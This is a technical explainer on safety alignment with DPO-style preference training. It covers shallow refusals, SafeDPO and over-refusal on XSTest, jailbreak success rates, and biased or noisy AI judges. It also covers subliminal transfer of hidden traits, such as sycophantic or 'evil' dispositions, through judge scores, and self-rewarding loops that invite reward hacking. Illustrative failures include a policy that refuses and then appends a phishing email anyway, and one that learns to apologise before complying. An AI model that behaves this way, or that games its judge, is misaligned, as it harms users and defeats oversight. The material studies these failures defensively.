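Even when DPO makes refusals more likely, it may do so mainly by changing how responses begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied pretrained and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama-2 and concluded that safety training can take a shortcut by changing the model's probabilities mostly over its first few output tokens.

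Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful prompt with "Sure" 60% of the time and with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 40% of the time. After DPO, it starts with "I" 99.9% of the time and "Sure" 0.1%. With β at 0.1, this change in the first token alone lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.39 for a pair whose chosen response starts with "I" and whose rejected response starts with "Sure". The model has learned nothing about how to continue if it does start with "Sure".

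That makes the safety training fragile. If an unusual prompt or random sampling leads the model to start its response differently, it may continue much as it would have before the safety training. Qi and colleagues think shallow training also explains why later fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's refusals.

Two theoretical papers attribute the effect to the training signal. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that early tokens receive a stronger signal because every later prediction depends on them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave later predictions close to those of the original model, however many steps the training takes. If either paper is right, more training of the same kind won't necessarily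 extend safety to later tokens.

Changing the training data or schedule can help. Qi and colleagues found that extending safety training beyond the first few tokens made models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training schedule on three models and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged schedule. Standard DPO therefore has some effect deep into a response, but much less than training can achieve.

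### SafeDPO

Some researchers have changed the objective itself to give safety more weight. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from pairs labelled for helpfulness and add a flag to each response, 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. They then apply three rules:

- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap the labels.
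- If both responses are unsafe, drop the pair.

Helpfulness therefore decides only between responses that are both safe, the same order of priorities that a developer can write into a judge's prompt. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(margin − Δ × (flag_rejected − flag_chosen))

where the margin is the same as in DPO. If both responses are safe, the extra term is zero. If only the rejected one is unsafe, the margin has to be larger by Δ to reach the same loss.

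Kim and colleagues set Δ to 10 and β to 0.1. At those values, training on a safe-over-unsafe pair continues at close to full strength until the margin approaches 10. The margin reaches 10 when the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has risen by about 100. They prove that Δ doesn't change the ideal policy, which never gives an unsafe response. In practice, though, Δ strongly affects training, and setting it to 50 made answers less helpful.

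A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. A classifier scored the harmlessness of its responses to the dataset's test prompts. Helpfulness is scaled so that the model scores 0 before preference training and 10 after DPO on helpfulness labels. The last two columns show results on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts.

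| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmless responses, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 10.0 | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 50.5% | 9.0 | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 1.0 | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 4.9 | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO was the safest, but it refused about one in eight of the harmless XSTest prompts, three times the rate of DPO trained on harmlessness labels. Cherednichenko and Klypa also found that SafeDPO increased over-refusal and made answers worse.

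Human raters judged 94% of SafeDPO's responses safe, up from 43% before preference training, while the share they judged helpful fell from 87% to 50%. The fall in helpfulness looks worse than it is, because raters were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so detailed advice on hiding cruelty to a pet could count as helpful.

Kim and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that the swapping rule matters more than the extra margin. Adding a margin Δ of 10 to DPO on harmlessness labels raised its harmless rate from 76.8% to 93.9%, most of the way to SafeDPO's. The swapping rule is still useful, since SafeDPO was also more helpful than that version, at 4.9 against 3.4.

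SafeDPO needs no reward model and trains much like ordinary DPO, but it also needs two safety flags per pair. A judge could supply these for the whole dataset for under $540, at Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per label. But Kim and colleagues used the dataset's human labels, so their results don't show how SafeDPO handles a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags a helpful answer as unsafe, SafeDPO may reverse the pair and then train on it at nearly full strength.

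SafeDPO doesn't remove likelihood displacement either. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's Gemma-2 runs, the chosen responses became less likely under both SafeDPO and DPO. The three rules also keep pairs in which both responses are refusals, the type that made the model less safe in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

### Alignment-Weighted DPO

SafeDPO treats a response as a single unit. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) train a model's written reasoning and its final answer separately. In about 15% of the failures they examined, only one part was sound. For instance, the model correctly reasoned that a request was harmful and then answered it anyway.

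The policy first writes several responses to each prompt. A judge gives three harm scores to each response, for its reasoning, its answer and the whole. Two responses become a pair if their overall scores differ by more than a set threshold. The loss is

loss = w_reasoning × DPO loss on the reasoning + w_answer × DPO loss on the answer

The reasoning and the answer are each weighted by their share of the difference in harm between the two responses. Suppose the rejected response's reasoning scores one point worse than the chosen response's, and its answer scores eight points worse. The weights are then 1/9 and 8/9, so most of the training goes into the answer.

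If the chosen response has the better answer but the worse reasoning, the two differences have opposite signs, and the formula gives one part a negative weight. Minimising the loss would then push that part's DPO loss up without limit. Setting negative weights to zero would avoid this.

Hu and colleagues tested four models on harmful SORRY-Bench prompts, in their original form and with 20 kinds of jailbreak. The table shows average attack success, with accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test in brackets.

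| Model | Fine-tuned on safety reasoning | The same, then Alignment-Weighted DPO | Ordinary safety fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.6% (44.1%) | 3.4% (45.2%) | 9.1% (41.5%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% (51.6%) | 0.6% (48.5%) | 1.0% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% (58.9%) | 0.8% (58.3%) | 1.0% (58.0%) |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% (55.4%) | 0.9% (54.7%) | 3.8% (41.5%) |

The last two columns differ in more than the loss, because the DPO models appear to have started from models fine-tuned without reasoning. The published DPO accuracies for Llama-2 and Mistral are also identical to two decimal places, so one is probably a copying error. Hu and colleagues did compare the two losses on the same data with Llama-3.1-8B, and the weighted version was better on both safety and accuracy. On the two newer Llama models, the weighted loss could improve safety only slightly, because DPO had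 already reduced attack success to 1%. Neither the safety measure nor the accuracy measure would detect over-refusal.

Building the pairs takes longer than any other step, because the judge has to score several responses in three ways. Reusing the pairs made with Llama-2 saves that time but leaves the other three models easier to attack. Attacks succeeded 1.7% to 3.1% of the time when those models trained on Llama-2's pairs, compared with 0.6% to 0.9% when each trained on its own.

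The method is also sensitive to the learning rate. On Llama-3.2-3B, raising it from one millionth to five millionths increased attack success from 0.6% to 6.9% and cut MMLU accuracy from 48.5% to 26.1%, close to guessing. Razin and colleagues used the same high rate in the runs where refusals collapsed, because it was the largest at which training stayed stable. The high rate may have made the collapse worse, but it can't be the whole cause, because refusal rates rose when they trained on filtered data at the same rate.

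### What to log during training

The loss alone can't reveal either weakness. On pairs written by two different models, it can fall almost to zero while the policy learns only a difference in style. Three other quantities are needed:

- **The chosen response's log-probability**, minus its value under the reference model and averaged over pairs. It's best to log pairs of two refusals separately from pairs of one safe and one unsafe response.
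- **The margin**, averaged over the same pairs.
- **The refusal rate on held-out harmful prompts**, measured on responses that the policy writes at that point in training.

They have to be read together.

| Chosen log-probability | Margin | Refusal rate | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Training is working as intended |
| Falls | Rises | Rises or holds | Probability is going to other safe responses; check answer quality and over-refusal |
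| Falls | Rises | Falls | Probability is going to harmful answers; stop and return to an earlier copy |
| Steady | Rises quickly | Holds | The policy may be learning style; check who wrote the responses |

Developers can also detect shallow training by separating the change in log-probability over roughly the first ten tokens from the change over the rest. If nearly all of the margin comes from those first tokens, the safety training probably has little effect on later ones.

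These checks should run every few updates. One pass through Razin and colleagues' roughly 370 pairs, in batches of 32, took only about 12 updates, so a developer who tested once per pass would have detected the damage only after it had happened. With 400 held-out prompts and a refusal rate near 75%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small enough to notice a decline early.

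Someone should also read a sample of the responses each time, because an automatic safety test may count nonsense as safe if it gives no harmful help. When Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered β to 0.01, DPO damaged Llama-3.1's writing so badly that its attack success rate became meaningless.

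## How a judge's errors and hidden preferences reach the model

Wrong labels can make a policy less safe even when DPO works as intended, and they are common. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training with unreliable preferences, cites studies that found wrong or ambiguous labels in 20% to 40% of pairs, from both human and AI labellers. How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether the errors follow a pattern, which is Lambert's distinction between biased and noisy labels.

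### Random errors

Suppose careful labellers would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, but a fifth of all labels flip at random. A ends up as the chosen response if labellers prefer it and the label doesn't flip, or if they prefer B and the label does flip:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

For any flip rate ε,

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε) × (true share − ½)

The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall from 2.20 to 1.05. With many similar pairs, DPO trains the policy towards a margin equal to these log-odds, so the policy learns a little less than half of the intended preference. It still prefers A, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

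Two variants of DPO use an estimate of ε to account for flipped labels. In the table, L is the DPO loss on the label as given, and L_rev is the loss with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The last two columns show the factor that scales each training step, at the start of training and at a margin of 3.

| Method | Loss | Log-odds learned when ε = 0.2 | Step factor, margin 0 | Step factor, margin 3 |
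|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | L | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO (cDPO) | (1 − ε) × L + ε × L_rev | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO (rDPO) | [(1 − ε) × L − ε × L_rev] / (1 − 2ε) | 2.20 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every hard label as a soft label of 1 − ε, or 80% here. This limits the margin on a single pair to 1.39, so the policy is less likely to memorise a wrong label. But across many pairs, flipped labels already weaken the training signal, and cDPO weakens it further.

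*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) subtracts the loss on the reversed label instead of adding it. Averaged over random flips, the resulting loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. In the example, it recovers the true share, (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90.

The correction is right only on average. rDPO takes larger steps than DPO on every pair, including the flipped ones, and relies on the correct labels to outnumber them. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate ε of 20% and 25 times at 40%. The step factor never reaches zero, so on a single pair the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, and developers have to stop training early.

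In the main test of rDPO, a small GPT-2 model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the rDPO model's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as with clean labels. The average was 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO.

rDPO was less successful on general chat. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels flipped at random. A reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so 50% means that the flips did no harm.

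| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than no correction at all, as the arithmetic suggests. rDPO recovered only part of the loss, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. RW-DPO, their own method, reduces the weight of pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. It also beat ordinary DPO when there were no added flips, with a win rate of 52.8%, so some of its advantage has nothing to do with finding them. At most half of the pairs it flagged had flipped labels.

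Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can work. Suppose a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and we know the true margin d between the two responses. Even the best guess about whether the label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). This error rate is 10% for a pair on which careful labellers would split 90–10, and 40% for one on which they would split 60–40. Developers therefore need second opinions on the response pairs for borderline safety questions.

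### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose a judge compares many pairs in which both responses are equally safe but one opens with an apology, and it chooses the apology 80% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose it half the time, and the labels would cancel out. At 80%, the log-odds in favour of the apology are ln 4, or 1.39. DPO matches those log-odds by raising the model's odds of an apology by a factor of 4^(1/β).

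With β at 0.1, the factor is about a million. A policy that opened 1% of its answers with an apology before training would do so in more than 99.9% of them afterwards. With β at 0.5, the factor is 16 and the share rises only to 14%. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and real responses also differ in other ways, but Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings produced a similar exaggeration.

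The habit of opening with an apology is merely annoying when a good answer follows. But if the judge also chooses harmful answers because they open with an apology, the policy can learn to apologise and then comply with a harmful request.

cDPO and rDPO can't correct this kind of error because they assume the same flip rate for every pair. They change how strongly the policy learns the judge's preferences, but not which preferences it learns. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with a known correct answer. When they tied the flips to an irrelevant feature, the preference that DPO learned pointed about 34 degrees away from the true one, compared with 9 degrees for correct labels. rDPO was also 34 degrees off, and RW-DPO only slightly better at 32.

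Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, found the same weakness in language models. They flipped UltraFeedback labels using a random rule based on features such as response length, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result, and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Method | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 75.2% | 65.7% |
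| rDPO | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 78.8% | 78.9% |

The last method, from Xu, Ye and colleagues, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from its features. The test favours this method because the flips came from the same kind of rule that it fits. However, the researchers let it use only the length features. A developer who didn't know that the judge liked apologies would have no reason to include them among the features.

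A strong and consistent bias is even harder to detect from the labels. If a judge nearly always prefers answers that apologise, its labels look the same as those a good judge would give if apologies did make answers safer. The developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels on the same pairs, to tell the biased judge from the good one.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match a reward model's scores instead of fitting the labels directly. This worked about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO or IPO on biased data. A reward model fitted to a biased judge's labels may inherit the bias, so it needs to be checked separately.

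### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a particular family of models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that judges tend to overrate models trained on their own outputs or those of a related model. They collected answers to the same 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned ones against one another.

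The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The researchers average this score over the two students.

The size of the bias depends on the pair of judges. For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, but about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar for a larger student model.

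Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students.

| Relationship between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The most relevant result for preference training comes from a test in which the teachers supplied only labels. The researchers fine-tuned each student on human-written answers, then ran DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o or Gemini. The leakage score was 5.2%, less than a quarter of the score when students imitated a teacher's written answers. A judge's labels can therefore shift the policy towards that judge's taste, but much less than its written answers do. The test used only one pair of students on general chat,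 so the effect with safety labels could be smaller or larger.

Style and format explain much of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the format had almost the same effect. The judges didn't seem to recognise their students, since they did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. But a small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers had taught a student 82% of the time.

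Warning a judge about its bias towards related models didn't reduce the bias. On pairs with human labels, the gap between errors in favour of related models and errors against them was 17.8 points without the warning and 18.3 with it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. A developer can't assume that a policy is safer when the judge finds no problems with it, because the policy may only have learned what that judge prefers.

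### A favourite animal hidden in number lists

Style is visible in the text, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They fine-tuned a student model on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love a certain animal, and the student came to prefer that animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found this kind of transfer in eight more fine-tuning tasks, though it varied widely. With news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

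In those experiments the biased model wrote the training data. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether it could pass on a preference just by choosing among a neutral student's own responses. They used two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge:

1. The student continues a list of numbers in five different ways.
2. The judge reads each continuation under a system prompt stating that it loves cats, and again under a neutral prompt. Software records how probable the judge finds the text each time.
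3. The continuation whose log-probability rises most under the cat prompt becomes the chosen response, and the one with the smallest rise becomes the rejected response.
4. The student trains on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO. Another copy trains on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

The score for each continuation is therefore

ln p(numbers | loves cats) − ln p(numbers | neutral)

The researchers then asked each student to pick its favourite from five animals, using 50 versions of the question. The table shows the change in preference for the target animal compared with a student whose judge had no favourite. The figures appear to be percentage points of probability.

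| Target animal | Labels as given | Labels swapped | Gap, first round | Gap, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The preference clearly moved in the judge's direction for cats and lions, but hardly at all for pandas. In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists, the judge scored them and training continued. The traits strengthened only when the students imitated the chosen lists, although the abstract describes them as strengthening over repeated rounds. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals.

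These labels are very different from ordinary verdicts because nobody asked the judge which list was better, and subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything except the effect of the animal prompt. The paper describes each label as a single bit of information, but the judge's scores also determine which two of the five lists form the pair, and there are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser.

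The effect was much less consistent when Magistrali and colleagues asked the judge to choose between two lists and averaged its answer over both orders. The student trained on the normal labels should have preferred the target animal more than the student trained on swapped labels. When the animal preference was only in the system prompt, this happened on none of the 50 questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With a judge fine-tuned to have the preference, the figures were 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas. These results don't establish that an ordinary verdict can pass on a hidden preference in a predictable direction.

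### The same effect through a judge's scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is closer to common practice. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, a judge scores each one, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. Kim and Choi didn't subtract a neutral judge's score, but the reward was still the log-probability the judge gave to the text rather than a rating of its quality.

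The student models had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, and each judge started from the same model as its student. A system prompt or fine-tuning gave each judge a favourite animal. The students wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, under rules that prevented them from naming the animals. Kim and Choi paired every run with another that had the same starting point but a judge with a different favourite, then measured how far apart the two students' preferences moved.

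The experiment had 48 settings, combining two students, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. In two settings, the student couldn't produce enough valid text. Transfer was statistically significant in 17 of the remaining 46, always in the direction of the judge's preference.

The effects were small. In those 17 settings, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed by about 2% to 18% between the paired students. The animals that students named in sampled answers changed in only two settings, one of them outside the 17, and neither change is convincing after allowing for the number of settings tested.

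In a further experiment, Kim and Choi traced the transfer to the difference between the two judges' scores. They split the reward into that difference and the average of the scores, then trained on the average alone. The policy changed just as much overall, but the transfer disappeared. In two settings, they also replaced the scores with ranks and saw no clear change in the transfer. A judge's ranking of responses can therefore be enough to cause the transfer, which is one reason the result matters for preference labels.

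Transfer depended heavily on which model did the judging. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 valid settings with judges from the other model family. They also detected none when they tried two 8-billion-parameter judges, one from each family, in eight settings where the original judge had transferred its preference. All these judges had measurable animal preferences, but they favoured different lists from the ones the student's own model favoured. Some transfer may still have gone undetected, especially since the original effects were so small.

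### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment with traits that matter more for safety. The judge's system prompt gave it a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the judge in the paired run preferred polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The table shows the effect after 80 training steps, relative to its variation between runs. Positive values are shifts toward the judge's preference, and bold values are statistically significant.

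| Student and text | Rude | Harsh | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | +0.10 | **+0.51** |
| Qwen, invented words | +0.20 | **+0.95** | **+0.42** |
| Qwen, numbers | **−0.57** | **+0.62** | **−0.41** |

Six of the 12 settings had an established effect at the end of training, and in two of those the student moved away from the judge's preference. Harshness transferred to Qwen through both invented words and numbers. The evidence for rudeness was weaker. With invented words, the effect was established partway through training but not at the end, and with numbers, it was reversed at the end.

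The paper concludes that undesirable dispositions reach the student's answers. These answers are the probabilities the student gave to statements about its own manner, and the choices those probabilities imply. The implied choices moved with the judge in three settings, all with Qwen, by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi didn't show that any student insulted a user or became more willing to help with a harmful request. The finding justifies testing for hidden transfer but isn't evidence of a serious change in behaviour.

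Before training, they also measured whether the trait shows up in the judge's scores for the student's own text, and whether the texts with higher scores are also the ones that would push the student towards the trait. These measurements could help with such tests. In the three settings where the second measure was weakest, no transfer appeared at any step. In the other nine, the student at first moved in the predicted direction, though in two it later reversed. The check can reveal a likely problem, but the developer must name the trait in advance and have access to the student's weights.

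### Choosing a judge

When the policy generates the responses being labelled, the safest choice on this evidence is a judge built from a different base model. Kim and Choi's results suggest that a larger model from the same family may be different enough, but Li and colleagues found some favouritism within families, so a model from another family is a better default. Using a copy of the policy as the judge is the riskiest option. It is convenient and can improve general quality, but hidden preferences transferred most clearly in this setup.

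Using a judge from a different model family than the student does not fully prevent hidden preferences from reaching the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to select preference pairs that look unrelated to a trait but produce it after DPO, even in students built from other models. The selection used prompts describing an extremely sycophantic model and an evil one. The pairs came from ordinary preference data, which probably contains more cues shared across models than lists of numbers do. Judges from different families can also share visible tastes, such as a liking for apologies.

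A panel of judges still makes the mistakes that its members share. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this point about safety methods in general. If three judges each mislabel 10% of pairs independently, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of pairs, but if they all mislabel the same pairs, it is wrong on 10%. A panel should therefore combine judges built from different base models. None of the experiments on hidden preferences tried a panel, so we don't yet know whether one would dilute those preferences.

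Dung and Mai also list collusion between the policy and the judge as a risk of AI feedback that human feedback doesn't have. In the animal-preference experiments, the preference transferred without collusion. The student trained in the ordinary way on scores that already contained the preference. Evidence that a judge doesn't intend to influence the policy therefore doesn't rule out transfer.

It's also better to ask the judge for a verdict under written principles than to use the probability it assigns to the response's text. The clearest cases of hidden transfer all relied on these probabilities, while ordinary verdicts gave weak or contradictory results. Verdicts still have visible biases, so the developer has to compare them with human labels. If people choose the response with an apology 52% of the time and the judge chooses it 75% of the time, the developer needs to change the judge's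 instructions or add more pairs in which the apology loses.

Reading the pairs one at a time won't reveal a hidden preference, because each pair can look normal. A filter that removes harmful words won't catch it either, since the number lists contained no words. Tools that examine the whole dataset are more promising. SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searches for a prompt that describes the hidden trait, and it recovered recognisable descriptions from the selected preference pairs. STIFLE, from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, finds and blocks hidden traits in fine-tuning data without reducing task performance.

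Developers can also adapt Magistrali and colleagues' swapped-label test by training one small copy of the policy on the judge's labels and another on the same labels reversed. They then compare the two on subjects that the principles don't mention, such as politics, brands or attitudes to other AI models. The comparison needs several pairs of runs with different random seeds. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the changes shared by both student models in a pair varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the hidden preference, so a single pair could easily miss that preference.

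## Repeated rounds and reinforcement learning against a judge

When a judge labels a fixed dataset, the policy can pick up only the judge's mistakes that are already in those labels. Many developers instead keep sampling new responses and sending them to the judge during training. This keeps the pairs relevant, but it also lets the policy find mistakes that the judge never made on the original responses.

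### Why fixed pairs go stale

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two mismatches between a fixed dataset and the policy. The first exists from the start if another model wrote the responses. The second grows as training changes the policy, even if the policy itself wrote the responses.

Suppose a policy initially writes phishing emails on request, and in every preference pair the judge has labelled a refusal as better than such an email. After some training, the policy no longer complies outright, but it sometimes refuses and then adds a phishing email as a "sample for staff training". No pair contains a response like that, so the data doesn't mark it as bad. Meanwhile, DPO keeps lowering the probability of emails the policy no longer writes.

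Guo and colleagues saw performance decline this way when they trained a model to write summaries. Gemini Pro, which they didn't use for training, compared the summaries with the starting model's. The win rate of ordinary DPO dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. When the model trained on new pairs at every step, its win rate kept rising and overtook ordinary DPO's after 4,000 steps.

### Four ways to use fresh responses

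| Method | How it works | When the judge runs | How to change the principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | The policy answers a batch of prompts, the judge labels the pairs, and DPO trains on them before the next round | Once per round | Edit the judge's prompt before the next round |
| Online DPO | The policy writes two responses to each prompt at every training step, and the judge compares them immediately | At every step | Edit the judge's prompt |
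| Reward model trained on AI labels | A reward model fitted to the judge's earlier labels scores each new response | Only before training | Relabel the pairs and refit the reward model |
| Judge's score as reward | The judge scores each new response, and reinforcement learning raises the score | At every step | Edit the judge's prompt |

Only iterative DPO has a natural pause in which people can check the labels before the policy trains on them. With a live judge, an error affects the policy within one step. A reward model adds its own errors to the judge's and becomes outdated, because it learned from older responses. When Guo and colleagues replaced the live judge in online DPO with a reward model, the new version won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the original.

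A live judge is affordable but slow. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or about 256,000 pairs in total. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per label, labelling them would cost under $2,560, or under $5,120 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, found that grading took 70% to 80% of the time in each training step. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes reducing such delays by generating new samples while the policy trains on earlier ones.

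The developer can change what the policy learns by editing the judge's prompt. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer short answers, the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to 90, and to 40 when they asked for very short ones. Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 out of five to 3.72 with the first prompt and 3.26 with the second, which was still slightly above the starting model's 3.19.

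On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, human raters preferred online DPO in 60% of comparisons and ordinary DPO in 4%, with the rest tied. Ordinary DPO trained on human labels of older responses, while online DPO trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels of the model's own responses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the labeller from that of changing the responses. The raters also scored overall quality, so the result doesn't show how often attacks succeeded or how often the models refused harmless requests.

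Fresh responses don't make up for a weak judge. Gemini Pro rated summaries from online DPO better than those from ordinary DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2 Large was the training judge, but only 36% of the time when the judge was the same size as the policy.

### Letting the policy judge itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made the policy its own judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. After DPO on 3,964 such pairs, the improved model created the 6,942 pairs for the next round.

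| Model | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Agreement with human rankings of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model seemed to improve at both answering and judging, but its answers also more than doubled in average length, and longer answers tend to win such comparisons. Yuan and colleagues didn't test safety and named it as future work.

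Later work found that the improvement in judging may not last. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran four successive versions of self-rewarding training with length control. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the reference ranking rose from 0.30 to 0.35, then fell to 0.25 and ended at 0.28. The paper's own method also trains the model as a judge, but its correlation also peaked in the second version, at 0.38, then fell to 0.33. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a judge that stops improving limits feedback quality and leads to reward hacking.

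Training can also stall because the chosen and rejected responses become too similar. Each DPO step depends on the difference between the gradients for the two responses, so the step shrinks as they converge. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports this convergence and proposes taking rejected responses from the original model. In safety training, this brings back the risk that the policy learns a difference in style.

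Self-judging doesn't always deteriorate. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on health questions, using the model's own grades. Its score on a hard test set, as graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 14.7% to 50.0%. When a frozen copy of the starting model did the grading during training, the score reached 44.6%. The model's ability to grade didn't decline, although its answers became longer and less clear. It graded with an average of 11 specific criteria for each question, taken from a benchmark that physicians annotated. This was much more guidance than Yuan and colleagues' model had, which may be why it didn't drift.

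In *SDGO* (2025), the policy judges the safety of both the request and its own response. It loses reward when it recognises a request as harmful but still gives a harmful answer. This can train a model to act on what it already recognises, but not to recognise harms it misses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves guarantees for a different setup, in which the reward is the policy's own log-probability for a response, so the guarantees don't cover a judge applying written principles.

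### How bias accumulates over rounds

In iterative DPO, developers usually make each round's policy the reference model for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that this carries errors forward and can make them worse. The formula for the best policy shows how. If the scores r and β stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, then after k rounds

p(y) is proportional to p_original(y) × e^(k × r(y)/β)

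Three rounds therefore change the policy as much as one round with β at a third of its value. One example is the judge that chooses the answer with an opening apology in 80% of otherwise equal pairs, with β at 0.5. The first round raises the share of answers with an apology from 1% to 14%, the second to 72% and the third to 98%. If the reference model stays fixed at the original, the share stays at 14% after the first round.

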